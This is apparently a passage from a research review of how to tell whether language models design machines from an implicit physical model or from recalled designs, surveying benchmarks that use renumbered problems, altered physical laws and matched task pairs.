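Having the language model fill in the design form immediately, without writing out any reasoning first, is the most direct way to separate an implicit physical model from explicit derivation. Under ordinary gravity, the language model could still pass by recall, so the last column of the table combines this rule with an altered task.

To enforce the rule, the tester has to turn off the hidden reasoning that many current models write before the visible answer, which requires a model that allows this. The form can also give the model room to calculate. RocketBench's prompt lets a model enter short calculations such as 32/4, which can add up to a fair amount of arithmetic across 28 boxes. The form should accept only plain numbers and put the mass first.

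In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff used restricted answer formats and special prompts to stop models from writing out their reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT). Across 43 benchmarks, mostly outside physics, they estimated that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of correctly answering a question that takes a person about three minutes with a calculator and paper. For frontier models, this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

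An engineer would probably need somewhat longer than three minutes for the rocket calculation, so a model might fail only because the problem was too long. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoning model may also do badly because a forced short answer is unlike anything it normally does. Results on the Earth version of the task, answered under the same rule, show how much the rule alone hurts performance.

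A success would also be open to dispute. As models do more reasoning without writing it out, one might silently work through the same equations it would otherwise have written down. By the definitions used here, that counts as an implicit physical model, since an internal process predicted the change correctly. Someone who thinks of implicit understanding as a feel for machines might disagree, and behaviour alone couldn't settle the question.

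### Comparing designs with published ones

The tests so far look for signs of recall in a model's mistakes. A tester can also check for recall directly by measuring how close each design is to the nearest published one. For rockets, this could be as simple as comparing each design's 28 settings with those of Calisto and other public designs.

*RoboBuilder* (2026) describes a way to do this for more complicated machines. Several AI agents designed robots to cross obstacles, and an image-recognition model converted a picture of each robot into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking robots. For each robot, the researchers then found the 50 most similar ones by other agents. Of these, 47% were designed for the same obstacle, compared with 10% expected by chance. The researchers also compared designs by parts and by function, which is useful because two rockets can look alike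 but have very different motors.

The researchers compared the robots with each other, not with published machines, but the result still shows why closeness between designs is hard to interpret. The agents may have converged because their training data described the same robots, or because there are only a few good ways to cross a given obstacle. Likewise, a rocket may be close to Calisto because both are sensible designs, rather than because the model recalled Calisto.

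A design's distance from published designs doesn't prove that it is original either, because developers rarely publish their full training data and the design's true source may be missing from the comparison. Measuring distance works best on an altered task, where the right design is far from every published one. If a model's 8.6 kg rocket for weak gravity has Calisto's fins and nose cone, recall is the obvious explanation.

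### One protocol

None of these tests is enough alone, but they complement each other fairly well. A combined protocol would be built around pairs of tasks, one ordinary and one altered, that are equally difficult apart from the change.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why matching the pairs matters. It stud

ies whether models answer questions about a document better when its subject is famous. It criticises an earlier benchmark for using different questions for familiar and invented material, because the difference between the sets could explain the benchmark's whole result. *MemoReason* instead keeps each question and replaces the names and numbers in it.

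The two rocket versions are already close to matched. They use the same two equations and are about equally sensitive to error, since a 1% error in mass changes the peak by about 2.2% on Earth and 2.1% under the weaker gravity. The tester should add a third version set in an imagined world where gravity is 9.81 m/s². If a model does badly there too, the strange setting is causing the errors, not the physics. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a similar control, one scene with ordinary physics alongside 14 that each have one altered law.

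The steps would then be as follows:

1. Write several dozen of these triples, covering different machines and different kinds of change, and add an impossible version of each.
2. Build a recall-only baseline, a program that finds the nearest published design and adjusts it by common rules of thumb. Keep only the altered tasks on which it fails. Yang and Wang applied a similar filter, dropping any of their harder problems for which a known textbook shortcut came within 10% on every answer.
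3. Have engineers who haven't seen the tasks do both versions. If their scores drop as much as the models' on the altered tasks, the drop isn't evidence of recall.
4. Write down what each explanation predicts before running any model. For the drag-free rocket, a mass within 10% of 8.6 kg could count as recall and one within 10% of 14.3 kg as physics, with everything else counting as neither.
5. Collect many independent first attempts from each model, with and without written working, and start a new session each time.
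6. Score the designs in a simulator that uses the altered physics, and report the altitude and mass of every rocket as well as the total score.

The fourth step guards against explaining results after the fact. Zhang put the predictions, prompts and pass marks for each imagined world in a file and took a digital fingerprint of it, so any later edit would show.

Each task needs many attempts because a model's results vary between runs. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of Yang and Wang's impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a new run begun about a day later with the same prompts. Xia and colleagues used 64 attempts per task, which would be reasonable here. The tester should count the designs in each band instead of averaging them. If half of a model's rockets weigh 8.6 kg and half weigh 14.3 kg, the average is about 11.5 kg, which is not the weight of any of them.

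Scoring by simulator also avoids relying on another language model to judge the working. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct final answers, and none of the four language models they tried as judges flagged more than about a third of the misstatements.

Researchers have already carried out most of these parts separately. A dash in the table means that no published example seems to exist.

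| Part | On design tasks | On physics questions and puzzles, or other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator scoring of first attempts | Simonds; Guo and colleagues; Xia and colleagues; Tiwary and colleagues | Chandra and colleagues |
| Changed laws or constants | – | Zhang; *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* |
| Matched pairs | – | Yang and Wang; Tighidet and colleagues (reading questions) |
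| Planted flaws | – | Yang and Wang |
| Baseline that uses only a rule of thumb | – | Semakin and colleagues |
| Restricting written working | Guo and colleagues, in part | Ward and colleagues (mostly not physics) |
| Human designers | Simonds, one person | – |
| Similarity between designs | *RoboBuilder*, not with published designs | – |
| Predictions locked in advance | – | Zhang |

Guo and colleagues' entry is partial because they compared designs made with and without a written chain of thought only on ordinary tasks. The hidden-laws study comes closest to testing design under altered physics, since its models build their own equipment, such as a pendulum to check whether gravity is tilted, but they build it to discover the law. Nobody seems to have told a model about a changed law and then scored the first machine it designed under that law.

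## Do models fail when familiar problems are reworded or renumbered?

A tester can alter a task while keeping ordinary physics, by changing only the wording, the numbers or the setting. Suppose the shelf bracket has to hold 420 newtons at 260 mm from the wall instead of 300 newtons at 200 mm. The formula now gives

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{6 \times 420 \times 260}{5 \times 120}} \approx 33 \text{ mm}$$

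A model that had memorized "25 mm" as the answer would get the altered problem wrong, while a model with a general method should do as well as before. If accuracy drops on the altered problems, some of the original successes may have come from memory.

Rewording or renumbering a problem reveals recall best when the problem is an exam-style question with one right answer, and all the tests below rely mainly on such questions. A design problem can have many acceptable answers, so a bar recalled from a sturdier shelf could pass both the original and the altered version.

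### Where the method came from

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and with a rule changed. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly every time in ordinary arithmetic. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8, so 5 plus 6 is written as 12 (one nine and two), it was right only 23.4% of the time. Telling it to work step by step raised this to 38.6%. It could name the next number 90% of the time in base 9, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions.

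Familiarity with a number base seemed to affect GPT-4's score, which was 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both used by programmers, but 38.4% in base 11. With sixteen worked examples, its score in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so the model could apply most of the method once it had seen it done. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. However, their tests change the rules of a task, so they are closer to tests with altered physical laws than to tests that put a new load on a bracket.

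*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates, generated 50 versions of each by changing only names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model, fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

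This is weak evidence of memorisation in the stronger models. The original scores come from only 100 questions, so o1-preview's drop is about three questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops would not be statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

Adding an irrelevant detail had a much larger effect. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five. With such details added, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. School problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so the models may have learned to use every number they see, and applying that habit would be a kind of recall.

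### Engineering problems in four forms

*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to engineering. It tested 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on about 1,760 problems, mostly from public benchmarks and university courses. Level 1 problems, such as finding the energy a drone uses from its power and flying time, need a single formula. Level 2 problems take several steps.

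Each of these problems came in four versions: the original; one with new wording, new numbers or both; one that supplied the relevant formulas and constants; and one reduced to bare mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 models.

| Form of the problem | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Altered wording or numbers | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Formulas and constants supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
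| Bare mathematics | 89.4% | 79.2% |

The alterations lowered scores by 1.4 points on the one-step problems and 5 points on the longer ones. At Level 2, the small models' scores fell the most. Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.4 points and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 9.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2.

Some of the 5-point drop may have nothing to do with memory. Zhou and colleagues had a language model write the altered versions and told it to make the answer "as difficult as possible" while keeping it correct. People checked the results, but a correct problem can still be harder than the original. Some problems also got only new wording, which leaves the answer the same, so a model that had memorised the answer could still have given it. The drop therefore mixes the effects of new numbers, new wording and possibly harder problems.

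The other two forms say more about where the models go wrong. One of the problems concerns a floating platform 2 metres wide that sinks 1 cm under a load of 60 kg, and the model has to find its length. To solve it, the model has to know that the platform sinks until the extra water it pushes aside weighs as much as the load. In bare mathematics, the problem is just a division:

$$\frac{60}{2 \times 0.01 \times 1000} = 3$$

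This form strips out the engineering context, but it also gives away the equation.

At Level 2, supplying the formulas raised accuracy only 2 points above the originals, so the models probably knew most of the formulas already. Supplying the finished equation raised it by 12.6 points. Many of the errors must therefore have come from deciding which formula applied and which quantity went where, a step that a designer with a good grasp of physics should do well. But the models still got about a fifth of the problems wrong when given the finished equation, which suggests that calculation errors or faulty questions were common too.

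Level 3, the closest to design, has 43 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling competitions, such as scheduling the pens on a sheep farm when births are unpredictable. Rewording these problems barely changed the models' average score, which was 5.37 out of 10 on the originals and 5.34 on the reworded versions. Human experts scored 8.7 on both. Zhou and colleagues see no sign of contamination in this result. But they changed only the wording, not the numbers or the path to the solution, so a model that remembered a published winning entry could have used it equally well on both versions.

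### Physics problems with new numbers

Changing the numbers appears to lower scores far more in a test of physics problems. In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 100 problems of moderate difficulty and three further versions of each, with the same physics but different numbers. The average score fell by 22.5 points, from 69% to 47%. The table shows six of the models.

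| Model | Original numbers | New numbers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79% | 51% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| o1 | 75% | 55% | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 51% | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 44% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 39% | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models often rely on superficial pattern matching. However, the two columns are scored differently. A model gets credit for an original problem with one right answer, but for a renumbered problem only if it solves every version. Occasional mistakes would therefore lower the second score even if the model had never seen any of the problems.

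We can estimate how much of the drop slips could explain, a calculation that Zhang and colleagues don't make. Suppose o1 knows how to solve a fraction $r$ of the problems and has a chance $q$ of getting any one version of those right, whether the numbers are old or new. Its two scores would then be

$$rq = 0.75, \qquad rq^3 = 0.55$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $q^2 \approx 0.73$, so $q$ is about 0.86 and $r$ about 0.88. Slips would therefore account for o1's full 20-point drop if it had a correct method for 88 of the 100 problems and slipped on one attempt in seven. That rate is plausible because an answer more than 1% off counts as wrong. For o3, the rate would have to be one attempt in five, which seems high for such a strong model, so part of its drop may have another cause.

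As a control, the tester could give each model the original problem three times and require three right answers. Slips would then be a less likely explanation for any remaining difference between results with the old and new numbers.

Even the original problems had been reworded. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the scenarios, and reviewers then paraphrased each question to reduce overlap with public text. To recall an answer, a model would have had to recognise the problem despite its new wording, perhaps from its numbers.

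The scores don't clearly support their suggestion that models trained with reinforcement learning cope better with new numbers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length, yet o3 had the largest drop of the 15 models. GPT-4.1, an ordinary chat model, tied for the smallest.

### Keeping the two versions equally hard

An altered problem may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Wu and colleagues discuss this for number bases. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, while sums in base 9 tend to have more digits, so neither is exactly as hard as base 10. New numbers can also make an engineering problem harder. A load of 300 newtons at 200 mm is easier to calculate with than 317 newtons at 213 mm.

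*MemoReason*, the reading test that keeps each question and replaces its names and numbers, deals with this more carefully. Tighidet and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia introductions on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo space programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article. To keep each version coherent, dates had to stay in order and related figures had to add up. If an article reported 14 casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the invented injuries and deaths also had to equal the invented total. Numbers had to stay fairly close to the real ones, which kept the arithmetic about as hard as before.

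This took about 200 hours. An AI agent drafted the questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them. Other benchmarks that use a language model to write altered problems could contain many errors if nobody checks them this thoroughly.

Even with these controls, all nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the article, their scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Arithmetic errors can't fully explain the drop, because for eight of the nine models it was largest on questions that involved neither calculation nor dates.

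Models rarely just recited the real fact, though, since their wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the original article only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar material evidently helps a model reason in some way other than letting it copy the final answer. Tighidet and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. They found no clear link between how much one model lost on an article and how common the article's names were in its training data. Part of the drop may come from the invented names themselves, since "Velanthor" is probably harder to keep track of than "France".

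Models seemed to do worst when articles mixed real and invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the real articles, 91.88% when 80% of the names and numbers were invented, and 92.30% when all of them were. Five of the other six models tested this way also did worse on some mixture than on fully invented articles, but the differences were under a percentage point and could be due to chance.

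If the effect is real, it matters for design tests. A tester who changed the thrust of one of RocketBench's commercial motors but kept its real name would create this kind of mixture, and a model might do worse with it than with a made-up motor, so an invented name would be safer. But *MemoReason* has no physics problems, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### Have the drops shrunk?

The scores from *GSM-Symbolic*, *EngiBench* and *ABench-Physics* come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do. In the first two, strong models' scores generally dropped less than weak models' scores. If that trend has continued, current models' scores should drop very little when the numbers in a short problem change. *ABench-Physics* shows no such trend, but its scoring makes the drops hard to interpret.

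*MemoReason* is the only one of these tests that includes models from 2026, and its drop did not shrink as models improved. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points, slightly more than the 6.6 lost by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Claude still had the highest score of the nine models on the fictitious articles. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

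Drops measured in points also look small when a model makes few mistakes to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.4 points over all the questions, but its error rate nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 7.7%. Similarly, the best models now get near-perfect scores on well-defined physics problems, but we can't tell from a high score on fixed problems how many more errors they would make with new numbers.

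### Copied answers and refilled templates

If a model stays accurate when a problem's numbers are changed, it can't have been copying final answers. By 2025, the strongest models mostly passed this test on short calculations, so wholesale copying doesn't explain their success well. But a model may still have memorised the solution as a template and put the new values into it.

For the bracket, such a template would be the bending formula with blanks for the load, the distance and the width. A model that filled in 420 newtons and 260 mm would correctly answer 33 mm. This counts as explicit derivation, but the model could do it without knowing why the formula holds or when to use a different one. *GSM-Symbolic*, *EngiBench* and *ABench-Physics* can't test for that knowledge, because all three deliberately keep the solution steps the same when the numbers change.

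A better test would choose new numbers that change which formula matters. Suppose the shelf must also not sag by more than 2 mm. With 300 newtons at 200 mm, the 25 mm bar sags only 0.6 mm, so strength alone determines its depth. Now move the load out to 600 mm. The strength formula gives a depth of about 42 mm, but a bar that deep would sag by

$$\delta = \frac{4 \times 300 \times 600^3}{200{,}000 \times 5 \times 42.4^3} \approx 3.4 \text{ mm}$$

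The bar has to be about 51 mm deep to keep the sag within 2 mm. The formulas for strength and sag are in any textbook, and only one number in the request has changed, but a model that repeated the strength calculation with the new number would answer 42 mm.

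## Can models reason correctly when the laws of physics are changed?

Changing a law of physics makes even a memorised formula wrong, so it is a stricter check on recall than changing the wording or the numbers. But the published tests involve quite different tasks.

Suppose gravity weakened with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of the square. To discover this law, a model would have to find the exponent by experiment. For example, it could double the distance, measure that the pull becomes about 2.8 times weaker, and infer the exponent, since $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$. To apply the law, a model would be given the exponent and use it to predict, for example, that tripling the distance makes the pull about 5.2 times weaker.

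Designing under the law would mean choosing something that has to work. If a spacecraft's engine can resist only a quarter of the pull at its present position, the craft has to move out to

$$4^{1/1.5} \approx 2.5$$

times its present distance. A designer who used the real law would stop at twice the distance, where the pull is still 41% too strong for the engine.

### Three imaginary worlds

In the most detailed altered-physics test, Dong Zhang (not the Zhang who led *ABench-Physics*) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds, five times each.

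In the first world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. A block reaches full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including a pendulum's swing, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit.

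Each trial has four stages:

1. Induction: the model reads 10 or 12 plain descriptions of what happens in the world and proposes rules that explain them all.
2. Formulation: it rewrites its rules precisely enough for someone else to apply.
3. Prediction: it uses the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
4. Review: it looks for mistakes in its earlier answers.

Every stage runs in a new session that receives only the finished text from earlier stages, so the model can't carry over hidden reasoning. The prompt mentions that the physics may be unfamiliar but doesn't give the law. It also bans technical words such as "acceleration" to keep the model from using ready-made concepts.

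The table shows how many trials passed.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

A trial fails if the model gets any rule wrong in either of the first two stages, or gets any of the five predictions wrong. In the first two worlds, the rules must also be reasonably few, free of repetition and linked to one another. GPT-5.5 got all the physics right in its five F = mv trials, but failed three of them only because its rules were badly organised. Without the requirement on how rules are organised, 9 of the 15 F = mv trials would have passed.

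Five trials per model are too few to rank the models, as Zhang acknowledges. The two language models that judged every answer also disagreed so often in all three worlds that a human had to settle the disputes. In the first round of marking, the human sided with OpenAI's judge in 14 of 17 disputes about the Aristotelian world but only 2 of 12 about F = mv. A study with a single automatic judge could have reported very different pass rates.

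### When the real laws creep back

Gemini failed the induction stage in four of its five F = mv trials, always because the rules it gave reverted to F = ma. Yet none of the 45 numerical predictions that the three models made in this world reverted to the real law, and Gemini passed the prediction stage in three of those four trials.

A model can predict the right numbers and still fail the induction stage, because one wrong rule is enough to fail it. For example, a model fails if it explains the block's steady pace by some hidden resistance. In real physics, drag can balance a steady pull, so this wrong explanation still correctly predicts that the block goes twice as far in twice the time. Something like this may have happened in Gemini's trials.

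The predictions were also easy. Given the rule that things fall at a constant speed, the models had to predict how much longer a stone takes to fall from a tower twice as tall. Another rule was that a block twice as heavy moves at half the speed, and the models had to predict the result of a race between a heavy block and a light one. The 45 correct answers show that the models could apply an unfamiliar rule when doing so took one step of simple proportion.

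In the Aristotelian world, remembered physics could help or hurt. Training data often covers Aristotle's mechanics, but usually as an error that later physicists corrected, and some failures came from those corrections. In one trial, Claude described bodies as "denser" in its rules, although density was a banned concept. In another, it predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber with no air.

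The expected answer to the feather question was that no such chamber could exist, because Aristotle held that empty space was impossible. But none of the 12 observations mentions empty space, so a model probably could not have reached that answer from them alone. A model that recognised the world as Aristotle's could have recalled it from training. This world therefore does little to distinguish reasoning from recall, though it is a good test of whether a model can set aside modern physics.

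### Right direction, wrong size

In Decay World, three of the observations include measurements. A weight on a spring, for instance, swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. From this a model can calculate what fraction remains after each second:

$$\left(\frac{3.7}{10}\right)^{1/100} \approx 0.99$$

The models then made 60 numerical predictions. All had the right direction, but only 37 had the right size. Zhang traces the 23 errors in size to relations from standard physics. Most often, the model assumed that some hidden energy was decaying and derived the quantity in the question from it.

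One question involves a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second and loses 1% of its speed each second. After 100 seconds it should be turning at $200 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 73$ radians per second. A model that took the 1% from the flywheel's energy instead would get about 121, because energy is proportional to the square of the speed.

An error like this would ruin a first-attempt design. Suppose an engineer in Decay World needs a flywheel that still turns at 100 radians per second after a minute. It has to start at

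$$\frac{100}{0.99^{60}} \approx 183$$

radians per second. An engineer who applied the 1% loss to energy would start it at 135, and a minute later it would be down to 74. Both engineers know that the flywheel must start faster than 100, but only one of them has a flywheel that works. Knowing the direction is more useful after a failed test, when it tells the designer which way to adjust.

The perfect score on direction is also weak evidence that a model found the law. Everything in Decay World declines, just as spinning tops slow down and hot tea cools on Earth, so a model could get every direction right by always answering "less."

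The strict rule also helps explain why no trial passed. With a 62% chance of getting each numerical prediction right, a model would get all four in a trial right only about 15% of the time ($0.62^4 \approx 0.15$), or in about two trials out of 15. One trial passed the prediction stage, but it had already failed the two earlier stages.

Some of the 23 errors may be defensible. Another question has a marble in orbit 1 metre from a heavy sphere, and the expected radius after a minute is 0.55 metres, because the radius shrinks by 1% per second. But the observations also describe a moving sphere that slows down by itself. If the marble's speed decayed by 1% per second, and gravity otherwise worked normally, the orbit would shrink by about 2% per second and end at 0.30 metres. (This calculation isn't Zhang's.) A model that answered 0.30 would have reasoned fairly carefully about a rule that allows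 two answers.

The clearest evidence of a problem with calculation comes from only three trials, two by Claude and one by GPT-5.5. In these, the model's rules passed both earlier stages, but the model failed the prediction stage. In the other 12 trials, a faulty rule could have caused a wrong prediction.

The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes, so a designer could not have relied on one to check its own work against an unfamiliar law. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in one of the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model's review reported no error.

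### Finding a law by experiment

Zhang gave models their evidence in a list, whereas *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had models gather their own by running simulated experiments, in which they chose inputs such as masses and distances and observed the results.

The test uses 108 altered laws, made by changing an operation or a number, such as an exponent, in 12 well-known laws from different areas of physics. Easy laws have one or two changes, and medium and hard laws add more. Each law appears once alone, once in a simple system and once in a complex one, which makes 324 tasks. When the law is part of a system, the model can't measure it directly and has to work backwards through other equations, which the prompt provides.

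The table shows how often four of the 11 models found the right form of the law.

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Hard law in a complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% | 40.3% | 5.6% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 2.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

When each law was tested on its own, GPT-5's score fell by only about three points as the altered laws moved further from the real ones. It should have fallen much more if GPT-5 had been relying on the real laws. Placing a hard law in a complex system lowered the score by another 47 points, so GPT-5's main difficulty was separating several effects at once. The other models lost far more on hard laws, but those laws are more complicated as well as less familiar, so we can't attribute the whole loss to recall.

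NewtonBench's main score excludes the values of constants because they are difficult to measure precisely. This is reasonable for a test of discovery, but a designer needs those values. If a designer used the right bending formula but assumed half the steel's real strength, the bracket would be about 40% too deep.

A model could also make a lot of progress in NewtonBench by starting from the real law and trying small changes to it. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *DiscoverPhysics*. They built 22 simulated worlds in which the model also has to work out which things matter. In one world, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In another, a force alternates between attraction and repulsion, and in a third, a steady drift carries everything in one direction.

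The model releases test particles and receives slightly noisy measurements of their paths. After up to 16 rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass, the model needs a program whose error is below 10% of the natural spread in the particles' paths and an explanation that scores at least 9 out of 10 when a language model marks it against an expert's rubric.

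Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single try and 50% in at least one of five tries. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, respectively. The best open model passed 4.5% on a single try.

Models that made accurate predictions didn't always explain the physics correctly. GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction errors, but Claude's explanations scored slightly higher than its explanations did. In one world where the pull weakened with distance in an unusual way, the open model Qwen3.5 submitted the familiar inverse-square law. The law was wrong, but its predictions were accurate enough to pass. An engineer could have used the law safely for distances like those in the test, but not necessarily for much larger ones.

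Wiemann and colleagues also examined 50 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 predicted badly. (Claude Opus 4.7 classified the mistakes, including its own.) In 16 of them, the model had the right idea but its program was wrong. In one world, two particles attract each other under a plain inverse-square law, much as opposite electric charges do. GPT-5.5 found the correct force in four of five runs there, but its program broke down when a particle passed straight through the centre. Because the force in that world resembles a real one, failing there isn't evidence that a model has trouble with altered physics.

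Other failures do suggest that the models had trouble giving up familiar assumptions. In the world with invisible particles, the models did not propose in any run that such particles existed. In one run, Claude measured an acceleration near some particles that was 6.7 times larger than the visible ones could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

Luck in choosing experiments mattered too. In the world with the switching force, one Claude run measured the particles over long periods, noticed that their velocities oscillated, and found the law. Another measured them only over short periods, saw what seemed to be an ordinary attraction, and confidently submitted that as the law.

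### How much does remembering the real law help?

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured whether models already knew the original laws, which none of the studies above did. They collected 118 problems from research papers in six disciplines, then gave each of 14 models only a description of the variables and asked for the published formula. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of a model's five attempts matched it. All 14 models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46.

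Huang and colleagues then created a new version of each law, usually by adding to the published formula, and let the models experiment on a simulator that followed it. The models recovered at least the published part of the new law 92% of the time when all of them had recalled the published formula, and 61% of the time when none had. They found the complete new law only 12% to 13% of the time in both cases.

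The Beer–Lambert law, for example, describes how light fades as it passes through a substance. When tested on an altered version of this law, all 14 models found the familiar formula within it, but none found the rest of the altered law.

Recall therefore seems to help a model with the familiar part of an altered law but only a little with the unfamiliar part. The averages include weak models that almost never found a complete law, which could hide an effect of recall in stronger models. But any such effect is probably small, because GPT-6, the best of the 14 models, found the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model had recalled.

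This study also suggests that the results from Zhang and from Wiemann and colleagues may understate what current models can do. On a scale that gives partial credit for the structure of the new law, GPT-6 scored 72.5%, compared with 58.3% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored nearly nine points higher than Opus 4.8.

### Noticing that something is wrong

All of these tests instruct the model to look for a law, but LongChang, the framework in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, instructs it only to explore and report what it learns. In a simulated room with some balls and boxes, the model can push, throw and carry things, and build its own equipment, for up to 100 turns.

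In one of the 14 altered scenes, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, gravity strengthens and weakens every six seconds. A discovery counts only if the model's report gives the full law, including when it applies, and the model's own experiments support every claim.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. The percentages are consistent with three runs in each altered scene, which would make Astra's result 7 of 42 runs. Astra usually supported its claims but often found only part of the law. In one scene, it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other but did not find how the attraction depended on distance. Claude Opus 5 stated the full law as often as Astra made discoveries, but the judge found unsupported claims in all its reports.

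Some models saw the strange behaviour and ignored it. In one scene, a hidden force drives a red ball north, except during a short pause after the model pushes or throws something. When the ball started moving by itself, Astra dropped its planned experiment to investigate, but Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its plan after seeing a similar restart.

Telling Astra that the room's physical laws might be altered, and giving it a clue about the scene, raised its discovery rate to 28.6%, about 12 of 42 runs. Noticing the anomaly was therefore only part of the difficulty. Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help, because Astra stopped after about 40 either way. Taking away its ability to build equipment lowered the rate to 4.8%. These differences are rough because there were so few runs.

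The models also reported strange physics where there was none. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile was slippery after comparing two pushes, but the ball was already moving before each push.

### Why are unfamiliar games easier?

Another test of unfamiliar worlds is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that aren't fully public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

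It got that score in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it writes. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything.

ARC Prize reports that the model turned each game into a compact symbolic description. The model's notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order, in a shorthand it had invented. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, and then shorten the first to 1. The games were new, so a remembered solution wouldn't have helped much, and this is good evidence that a current model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world and use them to plan.

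But the games differ from continuous physics in ways that make their rules easier to find and use. A mechanism in a game has a whole-number length, such as 2 or 3, and the same move in the same position always gives the same result. A single well-chosen move can therefore show whether a rule holds. In physics, exponents of 1.5 and 1.6 give nearly the same force over a small range of distances, so telling them apart takes precise or widely spaced measurements, and noise makes this harder.

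Errors also build up differently. A correct rule about a sliding block is still exactly correct after 50 moves, but a force that is 2% wrong may put a particle in nearly the right place at first and far from it later, especially if the particle passes close to another one.

The games also rely only on very basic knowledge, so they conflict with little that a model has already learned, and there is no equivalent of F = ma for it to fall back on. They have a goal, and finishing a level is a signal that the model has understood enough. In LongChang's free exploration, Astra gets no signal that its law is still incomplete. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have a narrow format and fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

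### From a changed law to a design

Nearly all of this evidence concerns discovery. The table shows what each test measures.

| Test | Discovering a law | Applying a law | Designing under a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Yes, from written observations | Yes, but the model's own version of the law | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, by experiment | Only through the accuracy of the model's formula | No |
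| Wiemann and colleagues | Yes, by experiment | Yes, through the model's own program | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, by experiment | No | No |
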